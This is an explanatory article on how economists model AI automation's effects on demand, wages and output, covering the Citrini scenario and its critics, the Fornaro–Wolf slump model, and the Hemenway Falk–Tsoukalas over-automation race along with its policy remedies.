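# AI automation in general-equilibrium models: erosion of consumer demand or productivity-led capital growth

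## How automation changes who earns and who spends

Automation is the use of capital, including AI systems, to do tasks that people used to do for pay. It lets an economy produce more from the same people and materials, but it also moves income from wage earners to the owners of machines, who tend to spend a smaller share of what they receive. Economists study the combined effect with general-equilibrium models, which are sets of equations that solve for incomes, spending, prices and production across the whole economy. In these models, a wage that one firm stops paying must appear elsewhere as higher profit, lower prices or lost sales at another firm. Some of the models predict that households will consume less, others predict more output, capital and consumption, and a few can produce either outcome depending on the numbers used.

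*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) notes that the fear of machines taking workers' livelihoods is at least as old as the Industrial Revolution, citing David Ricardo (1821) and John Maynard Keynes (1930).

### The Citrini scenario and two replies

The best-known recent version is *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a February 2026 essay by James Van Geelen, founder of the investment research firm Citrini Research, and the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah. Brady (2026), in *Fortune*, described its subject as AI that proves "fantastic for profits and disastrous for demand". The essay is written as a memo from June 2028, and Citrini (2026) presents it as a scenario, not a prediction.

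In the memo, AI improves and companies lay off white-collar staff, who then spend less. Companies that sell to consumers lose revenue, and they protect their margins by buying more AI and laying off more staff. Citrini calls this a loop with "no natural brake". By June 2028, US unemployment is at 10.2% and the stock market is 38% below its October 2026 peak. The memo says white-collar workers hold half of all jobs and account for about three quarters of discretionary consumer spending, so the layoffs hit most firms' most important customers. Many of those laid off find other work. A product manager who earned $180,000 a year ends up driving for Uber at $45,000, and thousands of people in the same position push down pay for existing drivers. Productivity booms throughout. The memo calls the result "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy.

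Falling sales would normally make companies cut their spending on equipment too. Citrini answers this with the example of a firm that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI suppliers grow even though its total costs fall. Half of the $30 million cut from payroll goes to those suppliers, who pay it out to chipmakers, builders, power companies and their own shareholders. The other $15 million goes to the firm's customers through lower prices or to its owners as profit. The whole argument depends on what these recipients do with the money, but the memo discusses them much less than the workers who lost it.

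The replies came within days. *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*, from the trading firm Citadel Securities, starts from an accounting identity. Somebody buys everything an economy produces, so if measured output rises, then consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise too. GDP therefore cannot soar while total demand collapses, and Ghost GDP, taken literally, cannot exist. But the identity does not rule out a depression, in which output falls until it matches what people are buying. Citadel Securities accepts that a lasting contraction is possible if labour income falls and neither investment, government transfers nor foreign demand makes up the difference.

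In *On that AI "doom loop"*, a client note from the consultancy Capital Economics, Shearing (2026) objects that Citrini reasons from single industries to the whole economy. If AI agents wipe out the commissions of travel agencies and insurers, those firms have less to spend, but the households and businesses that used to pay the commissions have more. Shearing does see one way in which total demand could fall. A small number of technology firms might capture the gains as excess profits and save them, which would reduce spending and income and raise unemployment. Governments could respond by taxing the profits and spending the proceeds. On balance Shearing expects the aggregate effect of AI to be positive, but the two-page note contains no model and does not measure the opposing effects on which this judgement depends. Both sides accept that AI shifts income, but they disagree about who receives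 it and whether the recipients spend it.

### Tasks, wages and the labour share

Most of this literature works out how much income moves by using a model of production developed by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. Their *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) treats production as a collection of tasks, each of which a firm assigns to labour or to capital. The tasks in an economy are ordered from 0 to 1, with a cut-off point J. Machines can do any task below J, while only people can do the tasks above it. Where both can do a task, the firm picks the cheaper one. An advance in AI raises J.

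A simple version of this, which Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, use in their study of slumps, gives total output Y as

Y = (aK / J)^J × (bL / (1 − J))^(1 − J)

Here K is the stock of capital, L is the number of workers, a is the productivity of a unit of capital at a single task, and b is the productivity of a worker at a single task. Buyers in this version spend the same amount on every task. If machines are cheaper than workers at every task they can do, the labour share (the fraction of national income paid for work) equals the fraction of tasks that people still do, 1 − J. If J is 0.4, workers receive 60% of income.

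Suppose J rises to 0.5, so the labour share drops to 50%. Demand for labour falls because tasks have moved from people to machines, which is the displacement effect. Output also rises because firms now do some of their tasks more cheaply, and higher output increases demand for the tasks that people still do, which is the productivity effect. The total wage bill is (1 − J) × Y, so the two effects multiply. If output was initially 100, it has to reach 120 for the wage bill to return to 60.

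Whether output rises that much depends on how much cheaper the machines are. The formula implies that, for given amounts of capital and labour, automating a small extra slice of tasks raises output by a percentage equal to the size of the slice times the natural logarithm of the cost of using a worker for the task divided by the cost of using a machine. When the two costs are equal, the logarithm is zero, so output doesn't rise, but workers' share of income still falls. Workers therefore do better when automation cuts costs by more. Starting from J = 0.4, wages rise only if the worker costs more than about 5.3 times as much as the machine. A system that halves the cost of a task raises productivity but lowers wages, at least until firms add to the stock of capital.

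In Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework, automation always lowers the labour share. An earlier draft, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), adds that automation may reduce employment and wages even as it raises productivity. New kinds of work in which people are better than machines have the opposite effect, raising both the labour share and the demand for labour. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect. They attribute the slow growth of US employment in the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. In these terms, Citrini argues that AI differs from earlier technology because reinstatement will fail. Its reason is that every new job used to need a human, whereas AI keeps improving at the tasks to which displaced workers would turn.

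### An economy of 100

The marginal propensity to consume, or MPC, is the share of an extra dollar that a household spends. Economists measure it separately for an extra dollar of income and of wealth, and the two values can differ widely. The example below uses the MPC for income.

Take an economy with no government and no foreign trade. Everything it produces is then either consumed or invested, that is, added to the stock of machines and buildings:

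output = consumption + investment

In an economy with output of 100, firms pay 60 in wages, and workers spend all of it. The remaining 40 goes to owners, who spend 20 and save 20. Consumption is 60 + 20 = 80 and investment is 20, so all output is bought.

Now automation moves 10 from wages to owners' income. This example holds productivity constant for now to isolate the effect of the transfer. Workers spend 10 less and owners spend 5 more, so consumption falls by 5, to 75, and owners' saving rises from 20 to 25. If firms want to invest 5 more, the economy makes fewer consumer goods and more machines, but output stays at 100 and nobody loses a job for lack of customers.

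If investment stays at 20, firms can sell only 95. They cut production to 95, which lowers total income by 5. With income now split evenly between workers and owners, households would have spent three quarters of that 5, so sales fall by a further 3.75, then by three quarters of 3.75, and so on. The process stops when output reaches 80, because owners then earn 40 and save 20, which equals investment. The transfer initially reduced spending by 5, but output ends up 20 lower. Wages fall from 60 to 40, twice the drop that the transfer alone would have caused.

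| Case | Output | Wages | Owners' income | Consumption | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| Income moves, investment rises by 5 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 75 | 25 |
| Income moves, investment stays at 20 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Income moves, output grows by 20% and investment rises to match saving | 120 | 60 | 60 | 90 | 30 |

In the last row, the automation that cuts the labour share to one half also raises output to 120, which returns wages to 60 and lifts total consumption to 90. Total consumption is already back at 80 once output reaches about 107. Between 107 and 120, the economy as a whole consumes more than before while workers consume less, so a rise in total consumption does not necessarily mean that workers have shared in it.

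### Potential output and the interest rate

Potential output is what an economy would produce at full employment. In the third row of the table, potential output is still 100 because the economy has the same workers and machines, but actual output is only 80. The gap exists because spending is too low to buy everything the economy could produce, which leaves some people out of work.

In a model with fully flexible prices, this gap cannot last. When owners try to save 25 and firms want to borrow only 20, lenders compete for borrowers and the interest rate falls. Projects that were not worth financing at 4% become worth financing at 2%, and saving becomes less attractive. The rate falls until investment equals saving at full employment. Economists call this rate, adjusted for inflation, the natural rate of interest. People without jobs also accept lower pay, and firms hire until everyone who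 wants to work at the going wage has a job. That wage may be well below the old one, and nothing in this adjustment returns to workers the 10 that went to owners.

Real economies adjust more slowly than this. Employers seldom cut pay in money terms, and many prices stay fixed for months. The central bank sets the short-term interest rate and may be slow to lower it, or may already have brought it close to zero, where further cuts stop working because savers can hold cash. In a model with these rigidities, such as Fornaro and Wolf's, investment need not rise by the missing 5 and the shortfall can persist. So the interest rate is, in principle, the "natural brake" that Citrini says is missing. It operates even in the memo's own scenario, where the yield on ten-year US government bonds falls from 4.3% to 3.2% as investors begin to expect weaker consumption. Whether a fall of that size would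 be enough is a quantitative question that can't be settled with a narrative.

### Three meanings of "erosion of demand"

Writers on AI use phrases like "erosion of demand" to mean three different things, and much of their disagreement comes from confusing the three.

In a spending shortfall, total spending is too low to buy everything the economy can produce, so goods go unsold and people lose their jobs. Lower interest rates or more government spending can help, because idle workers are available to meet the extra demand.

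Another mechanism is a demand externality, in which one firm's automation reduces other firms' sales and the firm ignores that loss when deciding whether to automate. Suppose ten firms sell to the same workers. One firm can save 3 by replacing staff, but the workers it lays off will spend 5 less, spread evenly across all ten firms. The firm saves 3 and loses only 0.5 in sales, so it automates. The other nine lose 4.5 in total, which is more than the first firm gains. If every firm does the same, all ten end up poorer, even though each foresaw the result. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas build their model on this mechanism. It concerns how much firms choose to automate, which is a separate question from whether the economy as a whole is producing below its potential.

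Finally, consumption can be lower than it was before automation even at full employment, when everyone who wants work at the going wage has it and all goods are sold. The second row of the table shows a mild case, in which the lower consumption pays for extra machines. These should raise output later, so households may end up better off. The worrying case is a long-run state in which consumption and the capital stock are both lower. Stimulus can do little here because there are no idle workers to put back to work. The outcome depends on who owns the machines and how income is shared.

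*The Demand Externality of Automation* (Bayraktar, May 2026) derives both "demand-base erosion" and "productivity-led capital growth" from the same equations by changing the parameter values. The model produces erosion when automation hits a large group of households with little wealth and a high marginal propensity to consume out of income while a few people own the gains, and growth when the productivity gains are large and ownership is broad. Despite the paper's title, this erosion is not a spending shortfall, because prices in the model's long-run economy adjust until markets clear.

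## A slump caused by falling wage income

A spending shortfall lasts only if something keeps the interest rate from falling far enough for firms to invest everything that owners want to save. Fornaro and Wolf's *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (April 2026) gives the most complete version of this argument about AI. In its central case, AI raises the economy's productive capacity by 10%, but output falls by 7% and many workers lose their jobs because there is too little demand for what they could produce.

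### Workers, capitalists and sticky wages

The model has two classes of household. Workers make up 90% of the population. They have no savings and cannot borrow, so they spend their whole wage every year. The other 10% are capitalists, who own all the machines and do no paid work.

In Fornaro and Wolf's model, capitalists enjoy both consuming and holding wealth for its own sake. The idea comes from Atif Mian, Ludwig Straub and Amir Sufi, who found that it fits the saving of the richest 1% of Americans. As capitalists get richer, their taste for wealth fades more slowly than their taste for consumption, so at a given interest rate, a capitalist whose wealth doubles consumes only about 13% more. Capitalists' marginal propensity to consume out of wealth starts at 1% a year.

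Production follows the task formula given earlier, and machines are always cheap enough that firms automate every task the technology allows. An advance in AI is modelled as a permanent and unexpected rise in J, the share of tasks done by capital. In a column for the policy site VoxEU, Fornaro and Wolf defend this choice with early evidence that AI raises firms' productivity, leads them to replace workers with capital, and lowers the labour share.

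Money wages adjust slowly, so employment can fall below the number of people who want to work. This slow adjustment also lets the central bank control the real interest rate (the rate after inflation). In the central case, the bank keeps the real rate where it was before AI arrived.

In this model, unemployed workers can't end the slump by accepting lower pay. A constant real interest rate keeps the real cost of using a machine constant, so prices move in proportion to money wages. If workers accept 1% less, prices also fall by 1%, and firms have no more reason to hire than before.

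### Why output falls

Firms pay out everything they earn. From output Y, workers receive (1 − J)Y and capitalists receive JY. Total spending must equal output, and workers spend all of their income, so

Y = (1 − J)Y + capitalists' consumption + investment

Subtracting the workers' part from both sides leaves

JY = capitalists' consumption + investment

Both items on the right depend on JY. A machine has to earn enough to cover the real interest rate r and the fraction δ of its value that wears out each year. Firms therefore build machines until the capital stock is

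K = JY / (r + δ)

In a steady state, where totals no longer change, capitalists invest just enough to replace the capital that wears out, δK. Their consumption depends on their wealth, K, and on the interest rate, r. So once the central bank fixes r, capitalists' income JY determines both their investment and their consumption.

Only one positive value of JY balances the equation. Investment is always the same fraction of JY, about 73% with the paper's numbers, whereas capitalists' consumption rises less than in proportion to it. If JY were higher, capitalists would receive more than they and the firms spent. If it were lower, they would receive less. That value doesn't depend on J itself, so a rise in J has to come with a matching fall in Y:

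new output / old output = old J / new J

The slump in the economy of 100 had the same pattern, but that example assumed constant investment, while Fornaro and Wolf derive it.

In the paper's numerical example, J rises from 0.40 to 0.43, so output falls to 0.40/0.43, or 93%, of its old level. The table below breaks down this change, with initial output set at 100 and the components calculated from the paper's parameters. The middle column shows what spending would be if firms kept producing 100 after automation.

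| | Before automation | Spending if output stayed at 100 | After the slump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' consumption | 60.0 | 57.0 | 53.0 |
| Capitalists' consumption | 10.7 | 10.9 | 10.7 |
| Investment | 29.3 | 31.5 | 29.3 |
| Total spending (rounded) | 100.0 | 99.3 | 93.0 |

With output at 100, automation shifts 3 of income from workers to capitalists, and workers spend 3 less. Machines now generate more income, so the capital stock that firms want, and with it capitalists' wealth, is 7.5% larger. Capitalists consume only 1.3% more, which adds about 0.1 to spending. Firms want to invest about 2.2 more because machines do more of the work. Investment therefore replaces most of the lost spending, but 0.7 of output goes unsold.

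The rest of the fall in output comes from feedback. When firms cut output by 1, they pay 0.57 less in wages, which workers no longer spend. They also need fewer machines, so investment falls by 0.31, and capitalists cut their consumption by 0.02. Each 1 of lost output removes about 0.9 of further spending, so an initial shortfall of 0.7 grows until output is down by 7. Investment ends where it started because firms want 7.5% more capital per unit of output but produce 7% less, and the two changes cancel exactly.

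Fornaro and Wolf also solve a version in which firms cannot change their investment. The initial shortfall is then four times as large, at about 2.9, because no extra investment absorbs the capitalists' saving. The feedback is much weaker, though, because investment doesn't drop when sales do. Output again falls by 7%.

The result in the first version is sensitive to small changes in spending. A permanent addition to spending from any source, equal to 0.7% of initial output, would keep output at 100. An addition of about 1.3% would restore full employment without any change in the interest rate. The strong feedback that makes the slump severe would also magnify any new source of demand.

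### Jobs, wages and missing machines

Workers lose more than the economy as a whole because they receive a smaller share of a smaller total. The wage bill falls from 60 to 53, or about 12%, and employment falls by about 13%. Both percentages are calculations from the paper's parameters; Fornaro and Wolf do not report them.

The employment figure depends on how much the existing machines could produce if everyone had a job. With the capital stock unchanged, the rise in J lifts that amount only from 100 to 100.6. Actual output is 93.0, and the production formula converts the gap into employment as

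(93.0 / 100.6)^(1 / 0.57) = 0.87

Real wages rise by about 1.4% for people who keep their jobs. Workers in this slump are therefore much more likely to lose their jobs than to take a pay cut, unlike the product manager in Citrini's memo, who ends up driving for Uber.

The economy would achieve the 10% gain in potential output only after firms had built the extra machines that automation requires, and in the slump they don't build them. Output ends up 7.5% below what the whole workforce could produce with existing machines, and more than 15% below the level it would eventually have reached at full employment. Fornaro and Wolf warn that anyone who looks only at unemployment may badly underestimate the loss.

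In the example, J makes half of its remaining rise each year, so by the formula output is already down 3.6% in the first year and 5.3% in the second.

Fornaro and Wolf call the calibration "highly speculative" and say that a careful measurement would need a much richer model. Their 10% gain is a compromise between optimistic forecasts and Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise output by about 1% over a decade. Acemoglu's estimate comes with a 0.3-percentage-point rise in capital's share of income, and Fornaro and Wolf multiply both numbers by ten. The size of the slump depends only on the change in capital's share, so with a rise of 0.3 points the same formula gives a fall in output of about 0.7%.

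### The paradox of productivity

In Fornaro and Wolf's model, a demand externality causes the slump. Each firm can cut its price and sell more by automating, but when all firms automate, their sales can fall. Fornaro and Wolf call this outcome a "paradox of productivity."

Whether a firm sells more or fewer units depends on two ratios:

new sales / old sales = (old price / new price) × (new output / old output)

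The second ratio is 0.93 for every firm. Tasks that machines already did keep the same price, so the firms that perform them sell 7% fewer units. Tasks that people still do become slightly more expensive as the real wage rises, and their unit sales fall by about 8%. Only firms that switch from workers to machines can cut their prices. Their sales rise if a worker cost more than 1.075 times as much as the machine that took over, and fall if a worker cost less than that. The 1.075 threshold is the new J divided by the old J.

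In the numerical example, a worker costs about 1.3 times as much as the machine. These parameters imply that unit sales rise by about 21% at the newly automated firms, while the firms doing the other 97% of tasks lose sales. The full paradox, in which the automating firms lose too, does not occur in the paper's own example because it requires a machine that costs only slightly less than a worker.

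Buyers spend the same amount on every task, so revenue falls by 7% at every firm, including those that automated. Fornaro and Wolf also describe lower profits, but firms in their model are perfectly competitive and charge only what production costs, so they earn no profit before or after the fall in revenue. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas study firms that have profits to lose and can foresee the damage.

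### How much depends on the two classes

The earlier paper *Monetary Policy in the Age of Automation* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2021) uses a similar model in which identical households both own the machines and do the work. When J rises, these households lose wages but gain the same amount as owners, and their consumption doesn't change at a constant real interest rate. Firms still need more machines, so investment rises, and total output rises with it.

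Employment still falls, because each unit of output needs fewer workers. With the 2026 paper's values in the 2021 equations, output rises by about 3% and employment falls by about 3%. Dividing households into workers and capitalists makes output fall by 7% instead and makes the job losses about four times as large.

Automation can therefore cause unemployment without moving any income between rich and poor. Brault, Haghighi and Yang (2026), three Bank of Canada economists, reach a similar conclusion in *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy*. Their model has one representative household and two sectors, only one of which adopts AI. Wages cannot fall in the short run, and automation leaves people in the AI-using sector without work unless the central bank cuts rates. Even AI that only makes workers more productive at their existing tasks has this effect, because firms at first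 pass only part of the saving on to customers, so sales don't grow enough to keep everyone busy. The class divide adds the fall in total output, which is the part of the argument that most resembles Citrini's.

In January 2026 Alex Imas, writing as aleximas, worked through a more extreme case of the same redistribution in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* In the model, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar of income and owners spend 20 cents. Households also have baseline spending that does not depend on income. It rises as goods get cheaper, but only until people have enough. In Imas's example, AI cuts the labour share from 60% to 5% and prices by 30%. Baseline spending rises from 38 to 40, but output falls from 100 to about 52.

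That version has no investment. Imas then adds investment and finds that the collapse happens only if interest rates cannot fall far enough. Imas answers the question in the title with "Probably not", because the labour share would have to fall very far, people have always found new things to want, and governments would probably step in before output shrank.

Fornaro and Wolf get a slump from a fall of only three percentage points in the labour share, and cheaper goods account for much of the difference from Imas's result. In Imas's basic equation, the same fall lowers output by about 5% if baseline spending stays at 38, but has no effect if baseline spending rises to about 40. Fornaro and Wolf's capitalists have no such baseline, so lower costs lead them to buy more only if their wealth or the interest rate changes. The slump is smaller the more rich households increase their spending in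 response to cheaper and newer products, but how strongly they respond is an empirical question.

### How much depends on the interest rate

The result depends even more on the fixed real rate, which keeps supply from affecting output. The equation that determines JY contains the interest rate, the rate at which machines wear out, and the capitalists' tastes, but not the productivity of machines or workers. At a constant real rate, if AI raised J from 0.40 to 0.43, actual output would fall by 7% whether the AI raised potential output by 1% or by 30%. The more productive technology would leave more people idle, which is hard to accept as a forecast.

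With the paper's parameters, the central bank holds the real return at 5.5%, but restoring full employment in the long run would require about 4.7%. This gap of only 0.8 percentage points separates a 10% boom from a 7% slump. When Fornaro and Wolf let the central bank aim for full employment, they get the boom, although inflation and the lower limit on interest rates can make that harder to achieve.

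To hold the real interest rate fixed in this slump, the central bank has to cut its nominal rate. With 13% of jobs gone, money wages drift down and prices follow. The wage equation that Fornaro and Wolf use in their simulations of inflation implies a fall of about 1.4% a year, so the bank has to lower its nominal rate by roughly that much. If it left the nominal rate alone, borrowing would become more expensive in real terms and the slump would deepen.

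The old rate is too high in the long run because the capitalists value wealth itself as well as consumption. If they cared only about consumption, the long-run real rate would depend only on their patience, as Fornaro and Wolf observed in 2021 about the single class of households in their model. Automation would not change that rate, and full employment would again be possible at 5.5%. Capitalists who value wealth will hold more of it at a lower return, so a larger capital share lowers the natural rate of interest.

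The calibration depends heavily on this motive. In it, capitalists value next year's consumption at only 57% of this year's, so they save mostly for the pleasure of being rich. Fornaro and Wolf take the figure from earlier empirical work, and their 2021 paper mentions other reasons why long-run spending might depend on the interest rate, including finite lives and saving against personal misfortune. The mechanism may therefore work without this unusual motive, but it would not necessarily produce a slump of the same size.

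Fornaro and Wolf say they are not predicting a slump or claiming that it is the most likely outcome. They call their view of AI pessimistic in some ways, because AI in their model only takes over tasks. If it also sped up scientific discovery, the economy might grow faster for many years. Firms would then invest more today to serve larger markets, and capitalists who expected to be richer would consume more, so AI might raise total spending even without help from the central bank.

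## Why competing firms may automate too much

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas ask why companies don't slow Citrini's loop of layoffs if they can see it coming. The firms in their model have profits to lose, unlike those in Fornaro and Wolf's, but they still automate, even though all of them would earn more if all held back.

The model shows a demand externality but not a spending shortfall, because prices fall until buyers take everything the firms make.

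### What one layoff costs the other firms

The model has a single sector with N identical firms. At first a worker does every task for a wage w. Each firm then chooses a share α of its tasks to hand over to AI, which costs c per task. Every automated task saves

s = w − c

Integrating AI into the firm's operations also costs money, and each task is harder to integrate than the one before. Once a firm has automated a share α of its tasks, integrating the next one costs kα.

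Each automated task puts one worker out of a job. A new job or government support replaces part of the lost pay. The worker's spending in the sector falls by

ℓ = share of income spent in the sector × share of lost pay not replaced × w

All N firms make the same quantity of the same product and sell it at the same price, so each receives 1/N of what buyers spend. When a layoff reduces total spending by ℓ, the firm responsible loses only ℓ/N.

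A firm therefore keeps automating until the saving on the next task, s, equals the integration cost plus the firm's own lost sales, kα + ℓ/N. This gives

share each firm automates = (s − ℓ/N) / k

If the firms chose one rate together to maximise their joint profit, they would count the whole of ℓ:

share that maximises joint profit = (s − ℓ) / k

The difference is the excess:

gap = ℓ(1 − 1/N) / k

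These formulas apply when both shares lie between zero and one. A monopolist bears the whole loss, so the gap is zero. The gap widens as the number of firms rises, contrary to the usual view that competition makes firms serve the public better.

### The race in numbers

In the paper's illustration, AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income in the sector, and 30% of lost pay is replaced. With a wage of 100, s is 100 − 30, or 70, and ℓ is 0.5 × 0.7 × 100, or 35. If there are many firms, ℓ/N is close to zero, so they automate twice as much as would maximise their joint profit. If k equals the wage, they automate 70% of tasks instead of 35%.

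The table shows results for one firm whose original wage bill was 100. Workers' income includes the pay they recover after losing their jobs.

| Share automated by every firm | Wages saved, less cost of AI | Integration cost | Lost sales | Change in profit | Workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 35% | 24.5 | 6.1 | 12.3 | +6.1 | 75.5 |
| 70% | 49.0 | 24.5 | 24.5 | 0 | 51.0 |

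As automation rises from 35% to 70%, wage savings and lost sales both double, but the integration cost quadruples. At 70%, the entire profit gain from automation is gone, and workers have lost about half their income.

With many firms, the owners' gain disappears exactly only when ℓ is half of s, as it happens to be in this example. If workers recovered more of their lost pay, owners would keep some of the gain, and if workers recovered less, owners would end up poorer than before AI. Owners also do better with fewer competitors. Seven firms would automate 65% of tasks, and their owners would keep about a quarter of the best possible gain.

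### Why a promise to hold back fails

If all the other firms stop at automating 35% of their work, a firm that automates 70% doubles its profit gain, from 6.1 to 12.3. If the others automate 70% and one firm stops at 35%, its profit falls 6.1 below its old level, whereas it would have kept its old profit by automating 70% too. Automating 70% is therefore the most profitable choice whatever the others do (a dominant strategy). A promise to hold back doesn't change this incentive, and rivals would find it hard to check how much of its work a firm had automated.

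The damage is greatest when AI is easy to install but only slightly cheaper than a worker. If integration were free and AI cost 80% of the wage, two or more firms would automate everything. With a wage of 100, each would save 20 per task but lose 35 in sales, so the owners would have been better off without AI. Ganz notes in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I.* (2026) that Karl Marx described the same pressure as coercive competition, in which each firm must adopt labour-saving methods to survive, even though together the firms undermine the market they all need.

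An agreement among firms to keep their teams could work under the assumptions of *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), a model of service firms that sell in a local market. If all the firms keep their teams and equip them with AI, the teams' pay supports local sales and no firm wants to change. If they all automate, the market shrinks, and a firm that then rebuilt its team alone would lose money because it would have too few customers to cover its payroll. Both outcomes are stable, but every firm earns more when they all keep their teams.

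If all the firms committed to rehiring at the same time, the commitment could therefore hold without further enforcement, because no firm would gain by breaking it. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, by contrast, firms would return to automating as soon as enforcement stopped. The local trap can arise whatever share of the firms local residents own, so keeping profits in the area does not necessarily prevent it. Better AI can also push firms from the good outcome into the bad one while the good one is still possible.

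### Taxes and other remedies

To reduce the gap, a policy has to change what a firm gains or loses on each automated task. The table applies formulas from the March 2026 version of the paper to a sector of seven firms, with the same costs and spending as before.

| Remedy | Share each firm automates | Share that maximises joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% |
| Universal basic income | 65% | 35% |
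| Tax on profits | 65% | 35% |
| Workers receive all profits | 61% | 35% |
| Retraining raises replaced pay from 30% to 65% | 67.5% | 52.5% |
| Four of the seven firms act as one | 50% for the four, 65% for the rest | 35% |
| Tax of 30 on each automated task | 35% | 35% |

A basic income adds the same amount to spending whether or not a firm automates. A tax on profits takes the same fraction at every level of automation, so it doesn't change which level is most profitable. Giving the profits to workers returns some spending to the sector, but most of it goes to a firm's rivals, and the effect shrinks as the number of firms grows.

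Retraining halves the gap by reducing ℓ, although firms automate slightly more because each layoff reduces their sales by less. If workers recovered all their lost pay, the gap would be zero. If they moved to better-paid jobs, layoffs would increase spending and firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this unlikely because workers who lost their jobs in the past suffered large and lasting falls in earnings.

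Under the automation tax, each firm pays for the sales that its rivals lose, ℓ(1 − 1/N). This is a Pigouvian tax, which makes people pay for the harm they cause others. Here it raises the cost of using AI for a task from 30 to 60 and reduces automation to 35%.

Whether owners benefit from the tax depends on how the government uses the revenue. At 35% automation, each firm gains 6.1 before tax and pays 10.5 in tax, which leaves its profit 4.4 below the original level. Without the tax, its profit would have ended up 1.6 above that level. If the government returned all the revenue to firms as a fixed sum, they would keep the full gain of 6.1. If it instead paid the revenue to all workers, and they spent half of it in the sector, owners would end up 0.9 above their original profit, slightly worse than with no tax. Workers' income would be 86 instead of 54.5. The tax can make both groups better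 off, but only if the government divides the revenue so that both gain.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would rather spend the tax revenue on retraining or insurance against lost wages. They acknowledge that a tax in one country might drive automation abroad, and that the government would have to measure how much each firm automates.

The US tax system currently encourages firms to automate. MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) reports effective tax rates of 25.5% on labour and 5% on software and equipment, drawing on a 2020 paper by Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo. They argue that this difference leads firms to automate work that machines do hardly any better than people. Equal tax rates would remove that incentive, but firms deciding whether to automate would still ignore the sales their rivals would lose as a result.

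In *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All...*, Santens (2026) supports the automation tax but disagrees with the paper about basic income. Under Santens's plan, firms could avoid the tax by sharing their gains through a four-day week at full pay, lower prices or payments to displaced workers. In the model, payments to displaced workers reduce ℓ, but lower prices don't bring back any revenue because households spend a fixed share of their income in the sector whatever the price.

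The dispute over basic income is partly about whether to judge it by workers' incomes or by its effect on automation. An unconditional payment would raise incomes without changing how much firms automate. The March paper's negative finding applies only to unconditional payments, since support limited to displaced workers does narrow the gap.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas have since softened their claims. In the March abstract, they wrote that wage adjustments, free entry and policies such as upskilling could not remove the excess, and that "only" an automation tax could. By August, in the abstract that Ganz quoted, they described "a transitioning economy" and still wrote that an automation tax could remove the excess, but had dropped the claim that only a tax could. In the November revision, they write that other remedies "need not" eliminate it. This is closer to their algebra, in which the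 excess also disappears if workers recover all their pay or if every firm joins a binding agreement.

### Where the saved wages go

The baseline model includes the drop in displaced workers' spending but does not track where all of their former wages go. In the many-firm example, each firm replaces a worker paid 100 with 30 of AI and 70 of integration on the last task it automates, so its costs stay the same. The displaced worker spends 35 less in the sector, and the model assumes that nobody else spends more there.

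But AI companies, chipmakers and the engineers who install the systems receive much of that 100. If they and their shareholders spent 35% of it in the sector, they would replace the lost sales. They would have to spend a larger share if some of the integration cost is disruption that nobody is paid for. Money that leaves the sector may remain in the economy, but the baseline model has no equations for the rest of the economy.

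The March paper includes an extension in which owners spend some of their profits in the sector. With seven firms and owners spending half their profits there, automation falls only from 65% to 61%. The effect is small because the integration cost uses up nearly all the saving on the last tasks automated, leaving almost no extra profit to spend. The extension still doesn't count spending by the people who receive the money spent on integration.

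The size of the sector matters too. If workers spent 5% of their income there instead of 50%, ℓ would be 3.5. With many firms, the rate that maximises joint profit would then be 66.5%, close to the 70% that competing firms choose. So the gap is large only if the sector sells a large part of what workers buy, and a sector that large would also sell to engineers and shareholders. Workers who lose their wages do cut their spending everywhere, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a one-sector model therefore understates the problem. But the people who now receive the money that paid those wages also spend it across many sectors.

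In *When Local Optimization Breaks Global Demand* (2026), Mike, a reviewer of AI papers who claims no expertise in economics, raises several of the same doubts. Mike questions the assumptions of a single closed sector, identical firms and owners who spend nothing, and notes that the externality could change sign if workers quickly found better-paid jobs.

Flexible wages reduce excess automation but don't eliminate it. If the wage fell from 100 to 80 as firms laid people off, AI would save only 50 per task, and competing firms would automate 50% of tasks instead of 70%. That would still be too much, because each firm would bear only 1/N of the lost sales. Falling wages could stop automation altogether only if they approached the cost of AI, which would leave workers poor even if they kept their jobs.

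In the baseline, output stays the same however much firms automate, so the lost sales revenue comes entirely from lower prices. Buyers gain from those lower prices, and economists usually treat the change as a transfer from sellers to buyers rather than as waste. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas leave out the buyers' gain because they measure the total loss by adding wages and profits in money terms. Their joint optimum is also the rate of automation a cartel would choose. The calculation therefore shows that workers and owners in the sector both lose from the race, but not that the whole economy does.

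The omission matters more when AI also raises output. In that version of the model, each firm automates further to take customers from its rivals. All the firms do the same, so market shares don't change and the gap widens. But the extra output makes goods cheaper, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure understates what buyers gain. They do not claim that more productive AI makes people worse off overall.

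The November abstract makes a narrower claim about the whole economy, that the mechanism "can survive in general equilibrium under adjustment frictions". These frictions are obstacles that slow the movement of workers or money to new uses. Without them, displaced workers could move straight to other jobs at the same pay, so ℓ would be zero and the excess automation would disappear.

### When displaced workers cannot borrow

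Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi's *Inefficient Automation* (2025) starts from the problem that people who lose their jobs often cannot borrow while they look for new work. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call it the closest work to their own.

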